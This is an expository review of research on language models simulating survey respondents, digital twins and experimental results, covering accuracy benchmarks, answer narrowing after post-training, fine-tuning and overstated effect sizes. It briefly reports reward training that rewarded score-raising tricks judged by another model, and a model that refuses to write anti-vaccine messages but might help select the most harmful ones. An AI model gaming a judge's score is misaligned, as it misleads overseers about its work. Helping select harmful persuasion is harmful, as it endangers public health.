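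Of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 at about 34.5 each. The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models generally did better. The assistant versions of Llama 3.1 scored −0.2 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), 16.6 with 70 billion and 28.4 with 405 billion. The score rises roughly with the logarithm of size, so each equal gain requires multiplying the size by about the same factor. Exceptions include the assistant version of Gemma 3, which did no better with 27 billion parameters than with 12 billion.

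Extra reasoning made little difference, raising o4-mini's score from 27.8 to 29.0 and lowering Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 40.8 to 39.5. *SimBench* suggests that step-by-step reasoning is too rational to imitate people's quick judgements. But reasoning did help Verasight's THESEUS, so its value may depend on the task.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on individual datasets ranged from −38 to 78. It scored 71 on three classic moral dilemmas, including the trolley problem, but −38 on a large set of less familiar ones. People have written a lot about the classic dilemmas, which may explain part of the difference. The model also did worse than a prediction of equal shares for each answer on jokes and on a test of Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate others.

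One of the 20 datasets, OpinionQA, comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), in which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' opinions with those of 60 American demographic groups. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that models without special training mirror the views of wealthy and educated Americans. The finding is now partly out of date. Santurkar and colleagues used token probabilities, a method that Meister and colleagues later found understates what models can reproduce, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on OpinionQA when asked for percentages for the whole country.

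Groups remain harder to simulate than whole populations. *SimBench* compared scores for the same questions with and without a named group. Naming a gender lowered the score by 1.2 points, naming a political affiliation or ideology by 5.0, and naming a level of religious practice by 9.9. The loss would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because *SimBench* selected the questions on which groups differ most.

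### Questions on which people agree and disagree

*SimBench* also compared 13 base models with their assistant versions. The benefit of post-training depended heavily on how divided people were, measured by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers are spread evenly. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on the questions with the most agreement. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes/no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. The base models did better on the most divided questions.

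Post-training raised the score by 4.7 points on average. A statistical analysis splits this into a gain of 6.5 points, probably from following instructions better, and a loss of 1.7 points from less varied answers.

This comparison is flawed because the researchers read the base models' answers from token probabilities but asked the assistants for percentages. When they also read the assistants' token probabilities, the assistants' scores were much lower, often far below zero. Post-training therefore harms the answers a model would produce one at a time more than the average gain suggests.

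The base models' advantage on divided questions may also reflect little information about people's opinions. A model that gave every option an equal share would do well on those questions and badly on the ones where people agree, and the base models show the same pattern. Researchers could test whether the base models do more than split their answers evenly by checking whether they identify the most common answer when people are divided.

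*SimBench* attributes the narrowing to what each stage of training penalises. Pre-training heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to something people write. Reward training mainly penalises it for answers with low rewards, so the model can drop a common answer with little penalty. But the reward alone can be enough to cause narrowing. In the three-answer example, the model still gives B a probability of 90% when training reaches its ideal result exactly.

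### Newer models, measured in respondents

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models, some much newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), on 961 questions from seven survey programmes, six of which also appear in *SimBench*. It expresses a model's accuracy as the size of an equally accurate random sample of people. A random sample of n people has an expected squared error of V/n, where V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the answer options and p is the share of the population choosing each option. A model with an average squared error of G is therefore worth V/G respondents.

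Claude Fable 5.2 was about as accurate as a sample of 23 respondents and GPT-6 Astra as a sample of 21, while small open models matched samples of 6 to 8. On a question that splits people 60/40, a sample of 23 has a typical error of about 10 percentage points per option. Assigning every option an equal share was about as accurate as a sample of 4, so Claude Fable 5.2's typical error was roughly two fifths as large as that of equal shares. In *SimBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's distance from people's answers was about three fifths as large as that of equal shares. The questions and measures differ, but this suggests that newer models have improved and are still far from accurate.

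On 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training, the best model was as accurate as a sample of 49 respondents. These polls came mostly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better. On Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and GlobalOpinionQA, the best model was only as accurate as a sample of 13 to 17. The worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

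Combining models hardly helped, because they tend to make the same mistakes. All sixteen together provided as much information as 25 respondents. When the best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second-best was off in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between two leading models is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

### Does optimising for accuracy make answers uniform?

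Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, argue that training for accuracy makes a model's answers uniform. "Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt without reflection. Li and colleagues generalise the earlier 70/30 example by proving that, for any number of opinions, a model matches a random person most often by always giving the most common answer. They call their explanation the accuracy-optimisation hypothesis and contrast it with the more familiar explanation that some opinions are overrepresented in the training text.

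One study tested GPT-4 and three assistant versions of Llama 3.1 on questions about abortion and unauthorised immigrants from the 2020 American National Election Studies. The personas covered 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion. On abortion, more than 95% of responses were the same in 40% of the human groups and 80% of GPT-4's simulated groups. On immigration, this was true of 30% of the human groups and nearly all of GPT-4's. The real difference is probably larger, because the human groups averaged only about 16 respondents, and small groups are more likely to agree by chance.

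After weighting, all four models matched people's immigration answers 55% of the time. About 55% of respondents chose the most popular option, so a model would get the same result by choosing that option for every persona.

The evidence that assistants concentrate on one answer is strong, but it doesn't establish the cause. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to next-token training. However, that training favours reproducing the human proportions over concentrating on the most common answer, as the log-loss derivation showed. All the models they tested had also gone through post-training, so their results can't separate its effects from those of pre-training.

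The hypothesis fits post-training better, because rewarding a model for matching one preferred or correct answer favours best guesses. Suh and colleagues' results show how much this goal can differ from matching a distribution. They tested Modular Pluralism, in which an assistant combines the output of models trained on different communities' writing. It misidentified the most common answer 56% of the time, compared with 73% for simple prompting. But its average Wasserstein distance from the human distributions was 0.285, which is worse than the 0.178 obtained by giving every answer an equal share.

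As a workaround, Li and colleagues suggest prompting the model with many detailed personas and averaging the answers. This can add variety, but it can also make the average worse, as it did in their own data on abortion. GPT-4's main answer was that a woman should always be able to choose. When the personas also stated a religion, the main answer became that abortion should be allowed only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. The model's match with women's answers fell from about 50% to about 35%.

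### Asking for the distribution

Asking an assistant for percentages avoids the narrowing of its simulated answers but doesn't repair it, because the model describes how opinion is divided instead of reproducing that division one answer at a time. In Meister and colleagues' tests, the same models' error was 9% to 44% larger when they wrote out a string of 30 answers than when they gave percentages.

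*When Synthetic Users Fail*, a newer study, also reports this benefit. On the General Social Survey, Jensen-Shannon divergences were 0.011 to 0.023 when models gave a distribution and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. The low divergences may partly reflect recall of the survey's data, however. In Bang and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on the General Social Survey but no more than 79 on any of the other six programmes.

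Models had more trouble matching the distribution of people's answers on less political subjects. Meister and colleagues asked 346 people how likely they were to read various books, then had models simulate Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Across five models, simulated Democrats answered "very unlikely" an average of 13% of the time, compared with 33% for real Democrats. Showing the models real results for similar questions reduced this stereotype considerably.

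Bang and colleagues measured how much such results help on 246 questions from American weekly polls. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents without any results in the prompt, 39 with the results of three other questions from the same survey, and 51 with half the survey. Adding twelve other models instead of survey results raised the figure by only 1.5. Results from other pollsters in the same week barely helped, so the gain did not come simply from giving the model recent news. Much of it came from closely related questions, such as ratings of several politicians, so a survey about an entirely new subject would probably benefit less.

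Whether it is better to ask for percentages or sample individual answers depends on the model. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models were more accurate when asked for percentages, but models trained on human behaviour tended to do better when researchers sampled individual answers. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, ranked second when sampled and last when asked for percentages.

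### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised dataset. For SubPOP, Suh and colleagues collected 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with the answers of 22 groups. They prompted a base model with a group and a question, and trained it to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the group's answers and the model's token probabilities. The model still learns to match proportions, as it does when predicting text, but these now come from a representative survey instead of from whoever wrote online.

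On OpinionQA, whose topics were not in the training data, fine-tuning reduced the average Wasserstein distance by 32% to 46% compared with the best prompting method. Llama 3 70B's distance fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Chance differences between samples of the same respondents produce a distance of about 0.031, so the remaining error was about three times that minimum.

The improvement also carried over to another survey organisation and to new groups. On questions from the General Social Survey, the distance fell by 39–42%. For groups left out of the training data, including all age groups, fine-tuning closed nearly as much of the gap between prompting and the minimum as it did for groups in the data. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B also gave similar answers for people with similar levels of education, which it had not done before. But both surveys were American, and Suh and colleagues leave open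 how well the method handles combined identities or changes in opinion over time.

What a model learns depends on whether its training data give a full distribution of answers or only one target answer. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared several kinds of fine-tuning on a small model. On questions about social trust, a version trained on single answers and a version trained on distributions matched average human answers almost equally well, scoring 0.815 and 0.814. On a separate measure of variation among groups, the single-answer version scored 0 and the distribution version scored 0.425.

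Even when fine-tuning restores variety, the simulated answers may still be distributed differently from people's. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, fine-tuning raised the average variance of answers to 22 questions from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the human figure of 0.10. But it didn't improve the ranking of questions by their average answer, and almost all the simulated distributions still differed significantly from the human ones.

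The strongest general-purpose assistants may now make this kind of training unnecessary for some uses. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a survey-trained system with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, which were given a few examples in the prompt. On the kinds of opinion survey used to train the system, all three had a total variation distance of about 0.061. On new questions, the two Claude models did better, with distances of 0.037 and 0.033, compared with 0.047 for the survey-trained system.

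### Fine-tuning on millions of individual responses

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on individual answers instead of group percentages. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. A model can still learn proportions from individual answers, because log loss is lowest on average when the model's predicted probabilities match those proportions.

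Socrates is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B. On studies it had not trained on, its predictions were 36% closer to the human distributions than the original model's and 15% closer than GPT-4o's. When the training data included some conditions of an experiment, predictions for the other conditions improved by 71%. The 71% figure is useful to someone extending an existing experiment, but the 36% figure is the better guide for a new one.

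These gains don't guarantee realistic variety. *Item-Mean Surrogates* examined the Socrates-DPO version and found that its answers had only about half the standard deviation of human answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, so it may have brought back some of the narrowing.

Newer projects try to avoid assistant habits from the start. *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained base models on 21.4 million interactions, such as conversations and role play, then used rewards to improve performance on particular tasks. Its 8-billion-parameter model came first or tied for first on 8 of 23 tasks, more than any single leading commercial model. But when another language model judged the replies, training also encouraged tricks that raised the score without making the replies more human, so starting with a base model doesn't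 remove the risks of later reward training.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) also argues that instruction and preference training make simulated participants too similar. Its model, Chiron, had a normalised error of 0.076 on the response distributions of studies outside its training data, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for leading general-purpose models. But the European survey system did worse than general-purpose models on new questions. This contrast may exist because experiments differ from opinion polls or because the two systems were trained on different data.

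### Unlearning what respondents would not know

Some simulated answers are too uniform because the model has learned the correct answer. Households asked about the past year's inflation give widely varying figures, but a model may give the official rate for every persona. The newer models in Aher and colleagues' study similarly tended to give the correct melting point of aluminium, whichever person they were simulating.

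Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as published inflation rates, while leaving the rest of the model intact. It might keep simulated households from all giving the official figure. But it doesn't teach the model how often people guess 3% or 10%, so the answers could vary and still not match the real distribution. It also helps little with opinion questions, which have no correct answer to remove. A fair test would compare the model's answers with those of real households in countries and years not used to tune the method.

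## Simulating particular individuals

A digital twin has to answer as one particular person would, including on subjects that the person has never discussed. This is harder than what a silicon sample has to do, since a sample can have the right shares of answers even if none of its personas answers like any real person. But a digital twin is easier to check, because researchers can put the same question to the person and compare the answers.

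### How to build a twin

Most digital twins are long prompts. A researcher collects information about someone, pastes it into the prompt and tells the model to answer new questions as that person.

One well-known study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), simulated individuals using interviews. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. It asked questions from an existing sociological project, beginning with the person's life story, and made up follow-up questions as it went. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then answered the General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money, and repeated all three two weeks later. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave GPT-4o the whole interview transcript and the questions.

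The other common source is a person's past answers. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) had 2,058 Americans answer 500 questions on their background, personality, cognitive abilities, economic preferences and more. The questions included 16 classic experiments on biases in judgement, which the researchers left out of the prompts and used to test the twins. Participants repeated the experiments in a final round, which showed how consistent their answers were. Anyone can download the data, whereas Park and colleagues restrict access to their interviews to protect participants' privacy.

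Park and colleagues' twins gave the same answers as the people they simulated on 69% of General Social Survey questions. People repeated their own answers 81% of the time when asked again, so the twins reached 85% of test-retest accuracy. The Twin-2K-500 twins were 72% accurate, or 88% of test-retest accuracy.

The two accuracy figures measure different things. Park and colleagues counted exact matches, while Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses. Their measure is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, with distance expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. On a seven-point scale, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 therefore scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

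### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues noted that these tests relied on well-known surveys and experiments, which may be in the models' training data, and that nobody had compared the Twin-2K-500 twins with simpler personas. They therefore invited the same participants back in 2025 for 19 preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and sharing news. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with about 128,000 characters of the person's earlier answers in the prompt.

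| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, answers drawn at random without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of answers about a person's character and abilities raised accuracy by only 0.002 over 14 demographic facts, which is not a statistically significant difference. They did more for the correlation across people. It was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins did contain some information about how people differ. But Peng and colleagues compare its average size to that of the correlation between height and intelligence. (It is above zero even with no personal information because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

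The twins' average answers also differed from people's by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was significant on 105 of the 164 outcomes.

Correlations tended to be higher on cognitive tasks and personality, and lower on politics and on questions where one answer sounds more respectable than the others. The result for politics is surprising because politics was the easiest subject in Verasight's polls, but Peng and colleagues' political questions were less familiar. One study asked what people think of donors who give to both parties, and a person's party doesn't determine the answer.

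### How accuracy can be high when correlation is low

Suppose three people rate three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives each person's answer, followed by the twin's answer in brackets.

| | Honesty is important | I enjoy big parties | Tax fraud is acceptable | Correlation across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 (6) | 3 (4) | 1 (2) | 0.98 |
| Ben | 6 (7) | 4 (5) | 2 (1) | 0.98 |
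| Cal | 5 (6) | 5 (4) | 3 (2) | 0.87 |
| **Correlation across people** | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

All nine of the twins' answers are off by one point, so their accuracy is 0.833. The correlations across questions are high because the twins, like most people, rate honesty higher than tax fraud. The correlations across people are zero. Ben's twin rates honesty higher than the other twins do, but Ben's own rating is between Ann's and Cal's.

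Dividing the twins' accuracy by test-retest accuracy makes the twins look even better. If people's second answers differ from their first by half a point on average, their test-retest accuracy is 0.917, and the twins reach 91% of it. But a program that gave everyone the average answers of 6, 4 and 2 would have an accuracy of 0.889, or 97% of test-retest accuracy, even though it uses no information specific to Ann, Ben or Cal.

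Test-retest accuracy isn't a strict upper limit on prediction accuracy. When people waver between two answers, a program that always picks the more likely one can match their answers more often than they repeat them.

Digital twins of real people show the same pattern as the twins in the table. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built Twin-2K-500 twins with six other models and got accuracies between 68% and 72%. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. The correlations across questions were medium to large.

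Park and colleagues' personality correlations are of this second kind, since they compare one person's five trait scores with the twin's five. In a 2026 revision of the study, which used a newer model, twins given only demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.73. But their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as giving everyone the sample's average scores.

### Five distortions

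Peng and colleagues also looked for systematic differences between the twins and their humans, and found five.

The first, called insufficient individuation, is that the twins stay too close to the model's generic answers. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. With all answers rescaled to a 0–1 scale, the twins' answers differed on average by 0.175 from GPT-4.1's answers without personal information, but by 0.252 from the answers of the people they simulated.

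The second is stereotyping. The full twins were only 0.132 away from personas given just demographic facts. The Scimex press release *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes this as answering like an average woman instead of an individual woman.

These distances are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose half of all people answer 0 and half answer 1, and nothing in the data predicts which answer a person gives. A twin that answers 0.5 is then half the scale away from every human and matches the generic answer exactly, even though no twin could be closer to the humans on average. The twins' tiny gain in accuracy over demographic personas is better evidence that they made little use of people's other answers.

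The third distortion Peng and colleagues describe is representation bias. Twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Some of this difference may come from the people rather than the model, because less consistent people are harder to predict. In Park and colleagues' study, participants' consistency over two weeks differed by 5.2 percentage points between the most and least consistent ideological groups.

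The fourth is ideological bias. Compared with the people they simulated, twins trusted others more, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, accepted hiring algorithms more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, also reports a "blue shift", in which richer persona descriptions make simulated answers more progressive. Park and colleagues did not find this. On 92 survey questions related to ideology, their most detailed twins leaned towards conservative answers by just 0.01 standard deviations. Their test didn't single out attitudes to technology, so the result is weak evidence about those.

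The last distortion is hyper-rationality. For example, the twins' answers showed far more knowledge of fees and surcharges than people's answers did. The twins also didn't show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior version of a product makes the original more popular, although the people they simulated did.

However, the twins tended to reproduce the textbook results of famous experiments, whether or not people did. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. People showed the effect in a less familiar study about green energy, but the twins did not. In the classic study about organ donation, the twins showed a strong effect and people showed none. The twins probably did so because GPT-4.1 had learned about the organ donation study in training.

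Zhang and Ma's digital twins had similar trouble, reproducing between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects in the Twin-2K-500 data. In one experiment, people see a high or low number before guessing how many countries are in Africa, and their guesses shift towards that number. The number had almost no effect on the twins based on Qwen 2.5 Max, because 99.95% of them gave the correct answer, 54.

### Would better models and richer data help?

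Peng and colleagues reran their studies with GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, two versions of Gemini and a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data. None did significantly better than the original GPT-4.1. The best setting was GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, did worse. Replacing the full answers with a summary a tenth as long worked about as well, so prompt length was probably not the problem.

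The strongest case for the developers comes from Park and colleagues' revision, in which they replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and tested for most of the same distortions. Three of its authors co-founded Simile and a fourth holds equity in it, although they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. Because interviews might simply contain the answers to survey questions, the researchers also compared every survey question with every interview question and dropped 27 near-duplicates. GPT-4o's score then fell from 85% to 83% of test-retest accuracy.

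The table shows how often Opus 5.5 gave the same answer as the person. The last column rescales this rate so that always giving the most common answer counts as 0% and people's own consistency counts as 100%.

| Information about the person | Same answer as the person | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| None, always the most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
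| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

By this measure, the interviews helped a lot, while demographic facts were almost useless. Combining interviews with survey answers also roughly halved seven of eight measures of distortion. For example, the standard deviation of the twins' answers rose from 70% to 87% of that of people's answers. These twins' answers matched their own human's 73% of the time and a generic simulation's 64% of the time, so they passed the individuation test that Peng and colleagues' twins had failed.

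They did not become less rational. In the economic games, predicting that everyone would make the sample's average choice produced an average error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The five kinds of twin did about as well, with errors between 0.27 and 0.29. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

Personal data probably helped more here than in Peng and colleagues' studies because it was closer to the questions. The most detailed prompts contained the person's other answers to the same survey. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. By contrast, few answers to the Twin-2K-500 questions reveal what someone thinks of a digital certificate for a luxury handbag.

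A comparison with ordinary machine learning supports this explanation. Peng and colleagues trained a statistical model on the same personal data, together with up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29. The data apparently contain little information about these outcomes, so a better language model wouldn't help much. The twins did about as well as a statistical model trained on 180 people's answers, which makes them useful when nobody has yet answered the question.

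Relevance also seems to matter more than quantity. Removing 80% of each interview lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Zhang and Ma predicted personality nearly as well from the answers most closely related to it as from all the data. Park and colleagues say that an interview about fashion would not be worth conducting for a task about exercise.

Newer models are more accurate, but they don't make better use of the interviews. Between GPT-4o and Opus 5.5, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 69.4% with an interview and from 56.2% to 60.4% with demographic facts, so the advantage of having an interview stayed at about nine points.

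### Predicting some answers from others

If relevance is what counts, twins should do well when the prompt contains answers on closely related subjects. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, using a survey from Taiwan's 2024 elections. They gave three open models a respondent's demographics and answers to 28 political questions, and had the models predict the respondent's answers to 14 others. Someone's trust in one institution, for example, might help predict their trust in another.

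| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 46.6% |
| Regression on demographics | 47.0% |
| Best language model (Qwen3.5 27B) | 52.1% |
| Random forest on demographics and the 28 answers | 58.3% |

A random forest is a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees. This one learned from about 960 other respondents' answers to the target questions, while the language models were "zero-shot", meaning they saw no such examples. Ku and colleagues point out that the best language model still reached roughly 90% of the random forest's accuracy. But compared with always guessing the most common answer, the language model improved accuracy by 5.5 points and the random forest by 11.7, so the language model achieved a little under half of the random forest's gain.

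The language models' prompts also included the population's response distributions, which a researcher with an entirely new question would not have.

Accuracy depended heavily on the topic. The language models averaged 67% when predicting which party respondents thought would best improve welfare, but only 23% when predicting where respondents placed themselves on an 11-point scale from independence to unification with China. The random forest reached 56% on the second question, so the answers were at least partly predictable.

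The random forest's answers also varied less than the best language model's. Their standard deviation was 72% of that of people's answers, compared with 84% for the language model. Under-dispersion is therefore a problem with best guesses in general, not just with language models.

Digital twins used in practice would also have to stay accurate over time. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a Dutch panel that surveys the same people year after year. The researchers built twins of 500 people from their answers before 2023 and had the twins predict their answers from 2023. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no personal information, 50.7% with 34 background facts, and 53.1% with a summary of past answers plus the earlier answers most relevant to each question. The best of the three models tested reached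 53.6%.

The distributions improved much more than the individual matches. GPT-5.4's average Jensen-Shannon divergence from people's answers fell from 0.530 with no personal information to 0.306 with the richest prompt. Part of this gain may arise simply because 500 different prompts produce a wider range of answers than one prompt repeated 500 times.

The twins were most accurate on questions where people mostly agreed and for respondents with typical answers. In both cases, the most common answer is already a good guess. Accuracy varied little by gender, age or household type.

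### Patterns within a person's answers

Even if a twin gets many individual answers right, it may not combine answers the way a real person does. Jia and colleagues grouped the Dutch respondents into clusters with similar answers, did the same with their twins, and compared the two groupings. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt scored at or barely above 0, and the other scored 0.13. A company that used these twins to divide its customers into types would get types that barely match the real ones.

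Personality questionnaires allow a more exact check. Each question is meant to measure an underlying trait. For example, agreeing that you are talkative counts towards extraversion. Before comparing two groups' scores, psychologists test whether each question is linked to its trait equally strongly in both groups, a condition called metric invariance. In Zhang and Ma's main test of Big Five personality, none of the comparisons between twins and humans met this condition. The link differed significantly for more than half of the questions, and was often stronger among the twins. The same extraversion score may therefore mean something different for a twin than for a person.

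Adjusting the twins' answers afterwards helps only in some respects. When Zhang and Ma forced the twins' overall distribution of answers to match people's, the correlations across people got worse. A regression that used some of the participants' real answers to correct the twins' errors worked better, removing most of the difference in average trait scores, but it hardly improved how well the twins' answers distinguished one person from another.

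## Predicting the results of experiments

A simulated experiment can succeed even if its personas are poor copies of individuals, because errors that are the same in the treatment and control groups cancel out. A reliable simulation would also save money, because testing ten versions of a message on people costs far more than testing them on a model.

### From two prompts to a treatment effect

In a randomised experiment, chance decides whether each participant receives a treatment or joins a control group. Typical treatments, according to Stanford University (2025), include a text, a short video or a game about a topic such as climate change or vaccines. Both groups then answer the same questions. To simulate this, a researcher gives some personas the treatment text and others the control text, and asks them all the same question. The simulated treatment effect is

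average answer after the treatment − average answer in the control group.

If personas who read a message rate a carbon tax at 3.4 out of 5 on average, and control personas rate it at 3.1, the effect is 0.3 points. Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the control group's answers, much as in Cohen's d. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, this effect is 0.25 standard deviations.

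Unlike a person, a persona can be in both the treatment and control groups of an experiment. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built personas from answers that thousands of respondents gave before the treatment. They then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 answer as each persona with and without the treatment, in separate sessions. This removes chance differences between the groups and makes the estimates very precise. In one experiment, the 95% interval for the simulated effect was 0.009 standard deviations wide, compared with about 0.11 for the human effect. But the model's answers could still be far from people's, because the interval only measures how precisely the researchers know the model's answers.

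### Seventy survey experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published a large test of the method in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents, along with each experiment's messages and questions, and asked it to estimate how those people would respond.

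The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. They were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which cancel out some individual errors by averaging many people's guesses. In a commentary on the study, the economist Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with the human forecasts worked better than either alone. The model's errors must therefore have been partly different from the human forecasters' errors.

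The correlation remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the end of GPT-4's training, so leakage doesn't explain the result. The model could still have learned from earlier experiments on similar subjects, but the human forecasters could have too. Open-weight models also did well.

The correlations were lower in a second archive, which covered 606 effects from 15 megastudies (experiments that test many treatments at once). Pooled expert forecasts did about as well as the model. The correlations may have been lower because the treatments in a megastudy usually share one goal, such as getting people to exercise. If the treatments all work about equally well, even a good forecaster will have trouble ranking them.

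GPT-4's accuracy was broadly similar across demographic groups, although Bickley reports that it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Pew's digital twins were especially error-prone for Republicans. These results are compatible because a model can misestimate how many Republicans support a policy but still accurately predict how much a message changes their support.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks, and tested some of these. The uses included piloting experiments, choosing which interventions to test and finding published effects that need replication. To examine misuse, they tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media content most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model might refuse to write anti-vaccination messages but still help someone pick the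 most harmful ones from an existing set.

### Right order, wrong size

GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Predictions can be this far off and still correlate strongly with the real effects. For example, if four messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the real effect.

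| | Message A | Message B | Message C | Message D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Predicted effect | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Error of the prediction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Error of always predicting zero | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The correlation between the true and predicted effects is 1, because multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number doesn't change it. Yet the errors are as large as if every message had been predicted to have no effect. More generally, if every prediction is k times the true effect, the predictions reduce the squared error by a share of 1 − (k − 1)² compared with always predicting zero. That share is 100% when k is 1, 75% when k is 1.5 and 0% when k is 2. Above 2, the errors are larger than those from always predicting zero, although the predictions still rank the messages perfectly.

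The real data look much like this example. Shao and colleagues reanalysed 156 comparisons from the archive for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.81 with the human effects, but their squared error was only 10% lower than if the model had always predicted zero. Multiplying the predictions by a single scaling factor, estimated for each study from all the others, made the error 66% lower instead. Most of the error therefore came from the scale of the predictions, which a researcher could correct with enough human results from similar experiments.

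Counting how often a simulation "matches" people can hide this problem. Shao and colleagues counted a match when a statistical test could show that the predicted and human effects differed by less than 0.20 standard deviations. GPT-4 matched on 58 of the 156 comparisons. Always predicting zero matched on 72, because many real effects are small. GPT-4's predictions were still informative about the other effects. They matched on 16 comparisons where zero did not, while random noise around zero would have matched on fewer than two of those.

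Whether the wrong scale matters depends on the decision. A campaign that wants the best of ten messages needs only the ranking. A researcher planning an experiment needs the size of the effect, because the number of participants required is inversely proportional to its square. Detecting a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% threshold. If a simulation predicts 0.2, the researcher will recruit about 390 per group and have less than a 30% chance of a significant result.

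Halving every prediction is not a safe rule either. Shao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate an experiment with 4,003 Americans, in which the treatment was a message that 79% of Americans think the country's people should try to fight global warming. The message shifted people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations, but the personas' beliefs by only 0.065, so halving that prediction would have made it worse. The model closely matched the effect on people's intentions to speak up about the climate, at 0.028 standard deviations compared with 0.007, but the message had hardly changed those intentions, and a prediction of zero would have matched too.

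### Effects that people did not show

In a 2025 study in *Nature Computational Science*, Cui, Li and Zhou reran 156 published psychology and management experiments with language models as participants. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. They did worse on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, perhaps because post-training makes assistants cautious about them. When the original study had found no significant effect, the models produced one in up to 83% of cases.

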